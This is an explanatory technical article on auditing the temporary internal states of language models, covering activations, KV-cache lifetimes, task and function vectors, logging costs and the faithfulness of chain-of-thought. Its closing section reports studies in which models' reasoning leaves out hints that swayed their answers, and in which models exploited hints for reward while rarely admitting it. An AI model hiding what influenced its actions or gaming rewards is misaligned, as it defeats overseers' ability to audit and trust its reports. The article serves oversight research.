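# Auditing and logging the temporary internal representations of AI systems

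## Learned knowledge and temporary state in a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Two sets of numbers go into each prediction. The weights, which number in the billions in most current models, are set by training and stay the same for every user until the developer updates the model. The activations are vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that the model computes while processing one input. The computer normally discards them within a fraction of a second. Information held only in activations, or in the cache that the server builds from them, is a transient representation, which exists for one context and lasts only until the system clears that state.

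Auditing transient representations means finding out what they encoded while the model performed a task. This requires recording or recomputing the vectors, converting them into a form people can read, and checking that the interpretation is correct. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company may have the full text of the session, but that text may show only an innocent request followed by the deletion. Whatever the model computed in between was in its activations, which a text log doesn't contain.

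### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or hybrids built around a transformer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Before the first layer adds to it, the vector encodes little besides which token is there.

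Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the residual vector h at each position, fixed weight matrices compute a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position p, the model compares the query at p with the keys at p and all earlier positions, converts the results into shares that add up to one, and adds a mix of the values to the residual stream:

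```
share(p, j) = exp(q_p · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_p · k_i / √d)
new h_p     = h_p + W_o · Σ_j share(p, j) v_j
```

Here d is the length of a key and W_o is another fixed matrix. (Real models first rescale h, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position so that word order matters, and run several of these "heads" in parallel.) The layer's second step is a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each position separately and adds its result to h. The next layer starts from the new h. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one of the highest-scoring tokens. For this prompt it picks "8".

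To answer 8, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers found "spider" in the residual stream at the middle layers. When they swapped the spider component for the one that stands for "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The method is far from perfect, but in the spider case there is little doubt that the model used the unstated word to reach its answer.

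The model appends "8" to the prompt and predicts the next token, which requires the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The server stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Engineers call the first pass over the prompt "prefill" and the token-by-token generation "decoding".

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates its size for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model has 34 layers and 4 key-value heads, each key or value is 256 numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes. Storing both keys and values therefore takes 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB, for every token. One residual vector for the same token takes 5 KB.

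### A fact in the weights and a rule in the prompt

A language model stores learned facts, such as that a spider has eight legs, in its weights. If a user opens a chat by writing that every invoice from a supplier called Kestrel counts as already approved for today, the model applies that rule for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, in which training adjusts the weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction about data a trained model has not seen before, which can be held in the context or, after further training, in the weights.

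The spider fact is stored in a particular version of the model. Anyone with access to that version can ask about it again next month, in different phrasings, and each answer is evidence about the same stored fact. Researchers can sometimes also trace such a fact to documents in the training data. These methods do not work for the Kestrel rule. Inside the model, the rule exists only in the activations and cache of one conversation, and another customer using the same model at the same moment is not affected by it. An auditor who tests the model a week later without the original prompt will find no sign of the rule, but this is not evidence that the rule was never in force.

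In one sense, the rule does change the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different MLP weights. The difference is "low-rank", meaning that a few vectors are enough to specify it. This may help explain how in-context learning works, but the stored weights don't change, so the model file is identical before and after the chat. A checksum of the weights is therefore good evidence of which model ran, but it can't show what a user taught the model during the chat.

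### How long each kind of state lasts

In most systems, closing a chat has no immediate effect on the internal state, because the server gets no signal that the chat is over.

The open-source serving software vLLM is a good example. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server divides the cache into blocks, and when a request finishes, it puts that request's blocks in a queue of free memory with their contents intact. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server takes the old blocks out of the queue and uses them again. Otherwise, they stay in the queue until a new request needs the space, and the server evicts the least recently used blocks first. An answer in the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout* explains that there is no expiry timer. The state of a finished chat may therefore last seconds on a busy server, but it could plausibly remain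 all night on a quiet one.

Other systems use timers, but these match the length of conversations poorly. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) applied a five-minute idle timeout to logs from a Qwen chat service. Sessions that had already ended accounted for 51% of what the cache held, measured in token-seconds (one token's state held for one second). The timeout also lost 27% of the reuse within sessions that were still going, because people stop to think for longer than five minutes. Operators increasingly move cached state out of GPU memory into ordinary memory, solid-state drives and remote storage, so an investigator who looks only at the GPU may miss it.

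Computing costs determine these lifetimes, regardless of what an investigation might need. Most reuse happens quickly. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* reports that, in two logs from a large cloud provider, 80% of reuse came within ten minutes in one and within ten seconds in the other.

*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) also reports that the chance a block will be reused falls roughly exponentially over time, so a provider has little commercial reason to keep it for long.

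The large providers publish how long they keep cached entries. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at each use. Anthropic also sells a one-hour option. The lifetime is counted from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes to generate, about one minute remains to send the follow-up. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI offers a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. It may keep entries longer, but it states in its data policy that the cached keys and values do not stay on its GPU machines past 24 hours.

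Text lasts much longer than any of this. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep sessions for up to two years if it flags them as violating its usage policy. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. Some products also write notes to memory files and add them to the prompt of a later chat. The Kestrel rule could be saved this way as a sentence, and the model would compute new activations from it each time.

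| What | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer deletes them; public access can end sooner, when the developer retires the version |
| Activations of one step | A fraction of a second, unless someone copies them out |
| KV cache of a running request | Until the reply ends, and then until the server evicts it |
| Reused prompt cache | Anthropic: 5 minutes from last use, or 1 hour. OpenAI, newer models: at least 30 minutes or 12 hours, at most 24 hours. vLLM: until another request needs the space |
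| Saved conversation | OpenAI: logs up to 30 days, stored conversations until deletion. Anthropic: agent transcripts until the customer deletes them |
| Memory files | Until someone deletes or overwrites them; with Anthropic's memory tool, the customer holds them |

Anyone who has the exact tokens and the same weights can often recover evicted keys and values by running the model again (replay). This is possible because fixed matrices compute the keys and values from the residual stream, which is determined by the tokens and the weights. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six open models of up to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 while recomputing everything, always taking its most probable token, and its two outputs were identical. The models were small and the outputs short, but the argument depends on the architecture rather than the model's size.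 Some newer designs keep part of the conversation in a running summary of fixed size and need more care.

vLLM identifies each cache block by a hash of the block's tokens, all the tokens before it, any images, and any add-on weights the operator had loaded. This list is a decent first checklist of what an exact log has to contain. A customer's own copy of a chat will usually lack some of this information. OpenAI, for example, places a hidden system message before everything the customer sends.

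### The three questions an auditor asks

The first question is what the model represented. In the spider example it was a single word, which the researchers could find only at certain layers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations at almost any point in a prompt showed which task the model was doing. But task vectors, which are activations that make the model do the same task in a prompt without examples, formed at only a few tokens.

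The auditor then has to ask whether the representation affected the action. This step is easy to skip, and Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show why skipping it is dangerous in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated everyday words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave four open models a plain list of the words visited on a long random walk across it. The models' vectors for neighbouring words gradually moved closer together, taking on the shape of the grid. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they had to continue the list immediately. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the grid was just as clear in their activations.

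A harder task gave a similar result. The models saw examples of a rule such as "two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. They scored about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when an observer can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. An auditor who correctly decoded the grid from the activations would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had acted on it.

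A representation can also affect one action and not another, so a claim that it affected the model's behavior has to specify which action. *Verbalizable Representations* tested this with passages in Spanish and other languages. The word "Spanish" was readable in the activations both when the model had to name a famous author who wrote in that language and when it only had to continue the text. Replacing the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model evidently used the passage's language in both tasks, but only naming the author relied on the representation that the researchers could read and edit.

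Finally, the record can be trusted only if the logged tokens are the ones the model actually processed, the weights are the ones that served the request, and any saved vectors come from that run rather than a later one. The tool that turned the vectors into words can also be wrong. Checking the record is harder with a closed model because the company under investigation usually holds the weights, the complete prompt and the logs, and an outside auditor sees only what the company hands over.

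## How representations for a single task form and change

In the Kestrel chat, an auditor would want to observe the rule about approved invoices while it is affecting the model's next word. The auditor would need to know which tokens and layers to look at, and what the rule would look like there. Most of the evidence comes from much simpler tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, because researchers can score them automatically. This evidence is still a fairly good guide to where a task is likely to appear in the activations, and to how an auditor could miss it.

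### Copying a task out of a prompt

Two groups worked out at about the same time how to copy a task from one prompt into another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". Their procedure goes like this:

1. Write a prompt with several examples of the task and end it with a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
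2. Run the model and copy the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This copy is the task vector.
3. Start a new run on a bare prompt, "Corn →", with no examples.
4. When the new run reaches layer L, overwrite the vector at the arrow with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Check whether the answer is "Yellow". Try different values of L on practice questions and keep the one that works best.

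The first prompt ended with a dummy query about plums, so the vector copied from it can't have contained the colour of corn and must have carried the task itself. If the prompt had ended with "Corn →" instead, the vector might already have contained the answer.

Across 18 tasks, seven open models given a task vector and a prompt without examples reached around 80–90% of their accuracy with examples. With neither the vector nor examples, accuracy was only 10–20%. The best layer was somewhere in the middle of the network in every model.

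Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. They gave a model examples of one task and replaced its representation at the arrow with the vector for another. With next-letter examples and a capitalisation vector, the model capitalised 77% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but they mostly relied on the vector.

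Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions. They first shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. They then replaced the output of one head at the last token with that head's average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that scored highest across many tasks:

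```
effect(a) = P(correct | shuffled prompt, output of head a replaced)
            − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

v_task    = Σ (average output of head a on intact prompts for the task),
            summed over the heads with the largest average effect
```

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads, and ten were enough. Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These are percentages of the questions that each model got right when it had ten examples.)

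A task vector contains everything in the residual stream at one position, including much that is unrelated to the task. A function vector is cleaner because it contains only what a few attention heads add there, but an auditor must first find the right heads on the same model, using tasks with known correct answers.

### The task vector appears just before the answer

The 2023 experiments covered only the last token of the prompt. Li and colleagues also checked the other tokens, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts consisted of question-and-answer pairs, so every example contained the same formatting tokens: a "Q", a colon, a line break, an "A" and another colon.

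They first trained simple linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt was about from a single activation. The classifiers were almost perfect at every formatting token. Vocabulary probably helped, since a prompt about capitals is full of country names, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary.

Li and colleagues then copied the activation at each formatting token onto the same token in a bare prompt. The activation at the colon before the answer transferred the task, but those at the other four tokens transferred almost nothing in most tasks, even though a classifier could read the task from all of them. They call the transferable kind "just-in-time" representations, because the model forms them just before using them, and they then fade until the next answer. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since an activation from the colon after "Q" partly restored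 the task when inserted at the final colon instead.

An auditor's classifier trained on the "Q" tokens could therefore identify the task correctly from activations that do little to produce the answer.

Longer answers are harder to audit from a single snapshot. Li and colleagues tested prompts in which the model had to do a different task on each of several words. The vector at the colon covered only the first task. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. Inserting those vectors alone did not fully restore the later tasks, so the information was probably spread over several tokens. A task's vector also differed depending on whether the task stood alone or began a longer chain. If an agent reads an invoice, checks the supplier and then issues a payment, a snapshot from the start of its reply may contain nothing useful about the payment.

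Some tasks don't fit into one vector. For 12 of the 14 simple tasks, more examples in the prompt produced better vectors. The two exceptions were counting how many of three words were colours and counting how many were fruits. The models got better at these with more examples, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector at a single layer doesn't capture. They saw the same failure in Qwen3 models.

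In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general account, conjecturing that a task vector works like one representative example distilled from all the examples in the prompt. If so, it should fail on "high-rank" mappings, roughly those with too many independent parts for one example to show, and they confirmed this failure in real language models. A business rule with several exceptions might well be such a mapping, though word puzzles are weak evidence for that.

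### What each example contributes

If a prompt contains ten examples and one of them is malicious, an investigator will want to know how much that one contributed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the contributions are close to additive. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and example i, and recorded the resulting function vector v_i. They then fitted one weight per position across a batch of prompts:

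```
v_full ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n
```

On Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real function vector (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means identical directions) and accounted for at least 87.5% of its variance. Inserting the sum into a bare prompt produced most of the real vector's effect.

The weight each example gets still depends on what else is in the prompt. If the task is to capitalise the first letter, the example "rome → Rome" is clear, but "Rome → Rome" could equally mean "copy the word". Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and found that the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. This difference grew when the examples could attend to one another. An investigator who deletes a suspicious example and reruns the model also changes how much the remaining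 examples count, so the difference between the two runs doesn't exactly measure the deleted example's contribution.

### The same task in another format

Todd and colleagues described function vectors as robust to changes in context. They inserted vectors into 20 other prompt templates and into ordinary sentences, and the vectors usually still worked. An auditor instead needs to recognise the vector that the model forms from a suspicious prompt, which may be in an unfamiliar format.

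A model's function vector for a concept can depend heavily on the format of the question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as "opposite" and "plural", from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Vectors for different concepts in the same format were far more alike.

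One of their tests shows that the vectors had picked up the language or format of the questions they came from. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". A function vector for "opposite" taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions mainly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

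Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in any format. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a concept vector, promoted "sweet" whichever of the three formats it came from. But concept vectors generally had weaker effects on the output, and almost none on prompts without examples. In all four models, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors. The vector that is easiest to recognise across formats is therefore a poor indicator of what causes the answer.

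Another difference is that the Kestrel user stated a rule and gave no examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares function vectors extracted from short written instructions with those extracted from examples. The two kinds of vector relied on different but partly overlapping parts of the model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to monitor the inferred task in a way that works for every kind of prompt. Until someone shows otherwise, an auditor should calibrate on prompts similar to the one under investigation.

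### Words that take on new meanings

A prompt can also change what the model associates with a word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, invented the word-grid task that Lepori and colleagues later used. They first saw the grid form in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At each point in the walk, they averaged the model's vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens.

They measured how well these averages matched the grid with Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

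```
E = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²
```

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

For example, four words might be arranged in a ring: apple, bird, sand, milk, and back to apple. A real model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Early in the prompt, the vectors might be apple (0, 0), bird (1, 1), sand (1, 0) and milk (0, 1). If bird and sand later swap places, the four words go around a square in the same order as the ring.

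| Pair | Neighbours? | Squared distance, early | Squared distance, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, bird | yes | 2 | 1 |
| bird, sand | yes | 1 | 1 |
| sand, milk | yes | 2 | 1 |
| milk, apple | yes | 1 | 1 |
| apple, sand | no | 1 | 2 |
| bird, milk | no | 1 | 2 |

The squared distances between neighbours add up to 6 early on and 4 later. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the energy falls from 12 to 8.

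However, energy can fall without the arrangement improving. If all four early vectors shrank to half their length, the energy would drop from 12 to 3, but the arrangement would be just as wrong. If all the vectors became identical, the energy would be zero. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with standardised vectors and got similar but noisier results. Lepori and colleagues divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs, not just neighbours. In the example, this gives 12/16 = 0.75 early and 8/16 = 0.5 later, and shrinking all the vectors equally doesn't change the result.

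Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. They took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

The old meaning of a word can remain in a model's representations after the context gives the word a new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two directions in which the vectors varied most still showed the normal order of the week. The new order appeared in the third and fourth directions. With enough context the model followed the new order, so an auditor who had plotted only the two strongest directions would have seen the normal order and missed the rule the model was following.

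### Does the model use the structure?

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the grid is a by-product. Transformers have some heads that copy information from the previous token, and induction heads that look up what followed the current token earlier in the text. Together they can find that "bird" once followed "apple" and predict it again. On a random walk, a word that followed the current one before is always a valid neighbour, so the model doesn't need a map of the grid to predict a valid next word.

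Copying from the previous token could also produce the map. Suppose the four words in the ring start as vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. Each neighbour comes just before a word about half the time, so copying adds the average of the two neighbours to that word. The squared distance between neighbours then falls to 1 and that between opposite words stays at 2, which gives the square in the right-hand column of the table. Arditi got the same kind of result with 16 random vectors and a four-by-four grid.

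The experiments on the real model partly support this. Llama 3.1 8B put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced that share to about 30% and destroyed the grid. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced it to about 40% but left the grid intact, so a model can have a clear grid and still perform poorly. Arditi acknowledges that the account doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, given that previous-token heads are active from the start.

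Ransome tested the grid directly in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by removing the three dimensions of the residual stream that contained most of it. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model makes some use of the geometry when it continues a walk, even if it relies mostly on copying.

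Using the grid for anything else is much harder. The models Lepori and colleagues tested could continue a walk when it was placed at the start of their own reply (the "prefilled" condition), but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to write an answer marker before the next word (the "instruction" condition). Longer walks didn't close the gap between the two conditions.

Induction circuits would explain this rather well. In the prefilled condition, the last token is a word from the walk, so the model can look up what followed that word earlier. But the last token in the instruction condition is the answer marker, and looking up what followed it earlier doesn't help.

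The models scored 40% on the harder task, applying a rule to the grid, but for a one-step rule such as "one square down", picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would already score 33%. Lepori and colleagues also found that the grid was less clear in the vectors for the same words when they reappeared in the examples of the rule, where the model needed it.

The same grid can therefore be inert when the model has to apply a rule but "deployable" (Lepori and colleagues' term for usable) when the model continues the walk. They also tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than the open models when the words were on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Stronger models released since then may do better.

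### Meanings that shift over thousands of tokens

A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and its representations can change along the way. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team. They used BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery BlocksWorld, a disguised version that replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles. It solved 35% of those with the original set of disguised names, writing about 16,000 tokens on average for each.

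The researchers used 15 sets of names. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the model's vectors for each action over a 100-token window and many puzzles, then subtracted the average of all the actions. They left out one set made of random strings, because the model recognised the puzzle and translated the names back. In the remaining sets, the vectors for the same action under different names grew more similar until around 7,000 tokens, when the similarity levelled off. By then, the vector for "attack" in a version where it meant "pick up" resembled the vector for whatever word meant "pick up" in another version.

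Three experiments tested whether this helped the model to solve the puzzles:

- **Adding late vectors early.** The researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and mixed them into new attempts between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Accuracy rose, by up to 10 points for some sets of names. From layer 20 onwards, vectors averaged over all the names worked better than vectors from the same names, and both beat random vectors.
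- **Replacing the vectors.** They overwrote the model's own vectors for the actions with the averaged ones. The model did better when each action got its own average than when the averages were shuffled between actions.
- **Subtracting the vectors.** Removing the adapted vectors reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with the best choice of layers.

These results support the same conclusion, but the effects are modest and come from one model on one kind of puzzle. In the early layers, even random noise improved accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the misleading everyday meanings. The model was also still reasonably accurate when every action had the same vector, so it must have had other ways to track the actions. The adapted vectors probably contribute to the solution without being essential.

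The adaptation also occurs outside reasoning models. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the same text to the base model from which QwQ was trained, its vectors converged in a similar way, though slightly more slowly. Any model that reads a long enough text may adapt like this, including an agent several hours into a job. An auditor's label for a word's vector may therefore fit at token 500 and be wrong at token 7,000. A probe trained on the everyday meaning of "attack" could raise a false alarm when the model is using the word to mean picking up a block.

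### Where and when to sample

Saving only one layer at one token will often miss the task representation. In Li and colleagues' prompts, only one formatting token in five reliably held a transferable vector. The best layer varied between tasks, and to find it the researchers had to search every third layer of the smaller models and every sixth layer of the largest. An auditor who checks the wrong token or layer and finds no trace of the Kestrel rule therefore has only very weak evidence that the rule wasn't in force.

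The last token before each answer or action is the best single place to start looking for a task's representation. For an agent, this would be the token just before each command, since a vector from the start of the reply may cover only the first step. Reading several middle layers is better than reading one. This advice extrapolates from short prompts with one-word answers, so anyone who relies on it should first check that a known task shows up where they expect it in their model.

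Tracking changes in a word's meaning requires a different sample. Park and colleagues averaged over 50 tokens, and Kharlapenko and colleagues over many attempts at many puzzles. An investigator usually has a single run and would need to save every occurrence of the word over a long stretch of it, which takes much more storage. Even then, the averages will be noisier than the published ones. For tasks like the two counting problems, the relevant information may be spread over so many tokens and layers that no single saved vector would reveal it.

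## Choosing what to record

An operator has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will go wrong. The text of the session takes the least space to store. The fullest record is the residual stream at every layer and token, which takes about 65,000 times as much space on a typical small model. The options below are listed roughly in order of size, and an operator can combine them.

| Record | What an investigator can find out later | What it loses |
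|---|---|---|
| Text only | What the user asked and what the model replied | The exact tokens, so a replay may differ from the original run |
| Exact tokens, model version and settings | What the model received and produced at each step, and often its activations too, by replay | The internal state, if the weights are gone or the replay doesn't match |
| Written reasoning | The reasons the model wrote down before it acted | Influences it didn't write down |
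| Probe scores | Whether a property chosen in advance seemed to be present | Every other property, and any way to check the probe |
| Fingerprints | Whether a replay matches the original run | All content |
| Selected activations | What the model represented at those layers and tokens, including with tools invented later | All other layers and tokens |
| KV cache | How the session would have continued from a chosen point | Part of what was in the residual stream |
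| Full residual stream | What the model represented at any layer and token | Very little, but testing what caused an action still requires the weights |

### Text and exact tokens

Exact tokens take up about as much space as text. A token id takes 4 bytes and a token of English is about four characters long, so 10,000 tokens take about 40 KB either way. But nobody can reliably recover the original tokens from the text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING". Software that later converts the saved text back into tokens may split it into "HAV" and "ING". The two versions look identical on screen but produce different activations.

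Agents make this worse. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a model writes a command without spaces after the commas and colons. The server stores the command as structured data and adds the spaces when it copies the command into the next prompt. Some servers also correct errors in the model's commands, so the log may contain a corrected command instead of the one the model wrote.

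Deleted reasoning is a more serious problem for an investigator. The default chat templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which turn a list of messages into a prompt, remove any reasoning the model wrote before the last user message. Some agent software sends terminal output or error notices as user messages, so a model can lose its earlier reasoning in the middle of a job. Someone reading the merged conversation would assume a plan written ten steps earlier was still in the model's prompt.

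The log should contain the token ids for each call to the model. If the prompt grows evenly to 10,000 tokens over 40 calls, saving every prompt in full takes only about 0.8 MB.

Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token ids of both the prompt and the reply on request. Customers of closed models may not have this option. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's public API provides log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, but not token ids.

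An investigator also needs to know which model was running and how the operator had configured it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which model version, prompt template and sampling settings produced the answer, which customers had access, and who approved the release. Many companies would have to piece this together from configuration files, experiment trackers and emails, although recording it in the log takes only a few kilobytes.

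### How much space the vectors take

Vectors are far larger. Take a 10,000-token session on a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers:

```
one layer  = 4,096 × 2 bytes × 10,000 tokens                  =  82 MB
all layers = 32 × 82 MB                                       = 2.6 GB
KV cache   = 2 (keys and values) × 32 layers × 8 heads
             × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 10,000 tokens          = 1.3 GB
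```

The cache contains less information than the residual stream, because one layer's keys and values contain 2,048 numbers per token and the residual vector contains 4,096. But the cache is easier to use in experiments, because an investigator can load it into the same model and continue from just before an action, perhaps with a different next message.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives measured figures for a much larger model, the open, trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Saving one layer for 3 billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression, which is 11 KB per token, or 110 MB for a 10,000-token session. Compression saved only about a quarter of the space, since the model's 7,168-number vectors would take 143 MB uncompressed for the same session.

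The table gives uncompressed sizes for both models.

| Record | 8B model, one session | 8B model, a million sessions a day | Kimi K2 Thinking, one session | Kimi K2 Thinking, a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids | 40 KB | 40 GB | 40 KB | 40 GB |
| One layer | 82 MB | 82 TB | 143 MB | 143 TB |
| All layers | 2.6 GB | 2,600 TB | 8.7 GB | 8,700 TB |
| KV cache | 1.3 GB | 1,300 TB | 0.7 GB | 700 TB |

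Kimi K2 has a smaller cache than the 8-billion-parameter model despite having 61 layers, because it stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every head.

Saving only selected activations takes much less storage. If an agent takes 20 actions in a session, saving five middle layers at the last token before each action requires 20 × 5 × 8 KB, or 0.8 MB. Probe scores require 20 KB per probe, at 2 bytes per token, and a fingerprint of 8 bytes per token would require 80 KB. But nobody can re-examine a probe score on its own. If the probe had confused two meanings of "attack", the saved score would not show it.

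The operator should also keep a copy of the weights for replay. For the 8-billion-parameter model this takes 16 GB, about as much as one layer's activations from 200 sessions.

### Written reasoning as a log

A reasoning model's chain of thought takes no more space to store than other tokens. Investigators will often want to read it first, but it can leave out what influenced the model.

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Where reinforcement learning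 had led models to exploit such hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with more explicit hints. In 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before.

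These numbers depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. It gave 97.3% for the professor hint, but the figure was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. An investigator would have the same difficulty with a real log, because a reason can appear in the text even when it is unclear how much it mattered.

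DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its 2025 result. Young suggests that clearer hints and different judging contributed, and that the provider may also have updated the model since the earlier result. Young recorded the model's name, the full text, token counts and a timestamp for every run, but these weren't enough to rule out an update. This is a good reason to log a hash of the weights wherever the operator has access to them.

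Final answers omit much more than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and the answers:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

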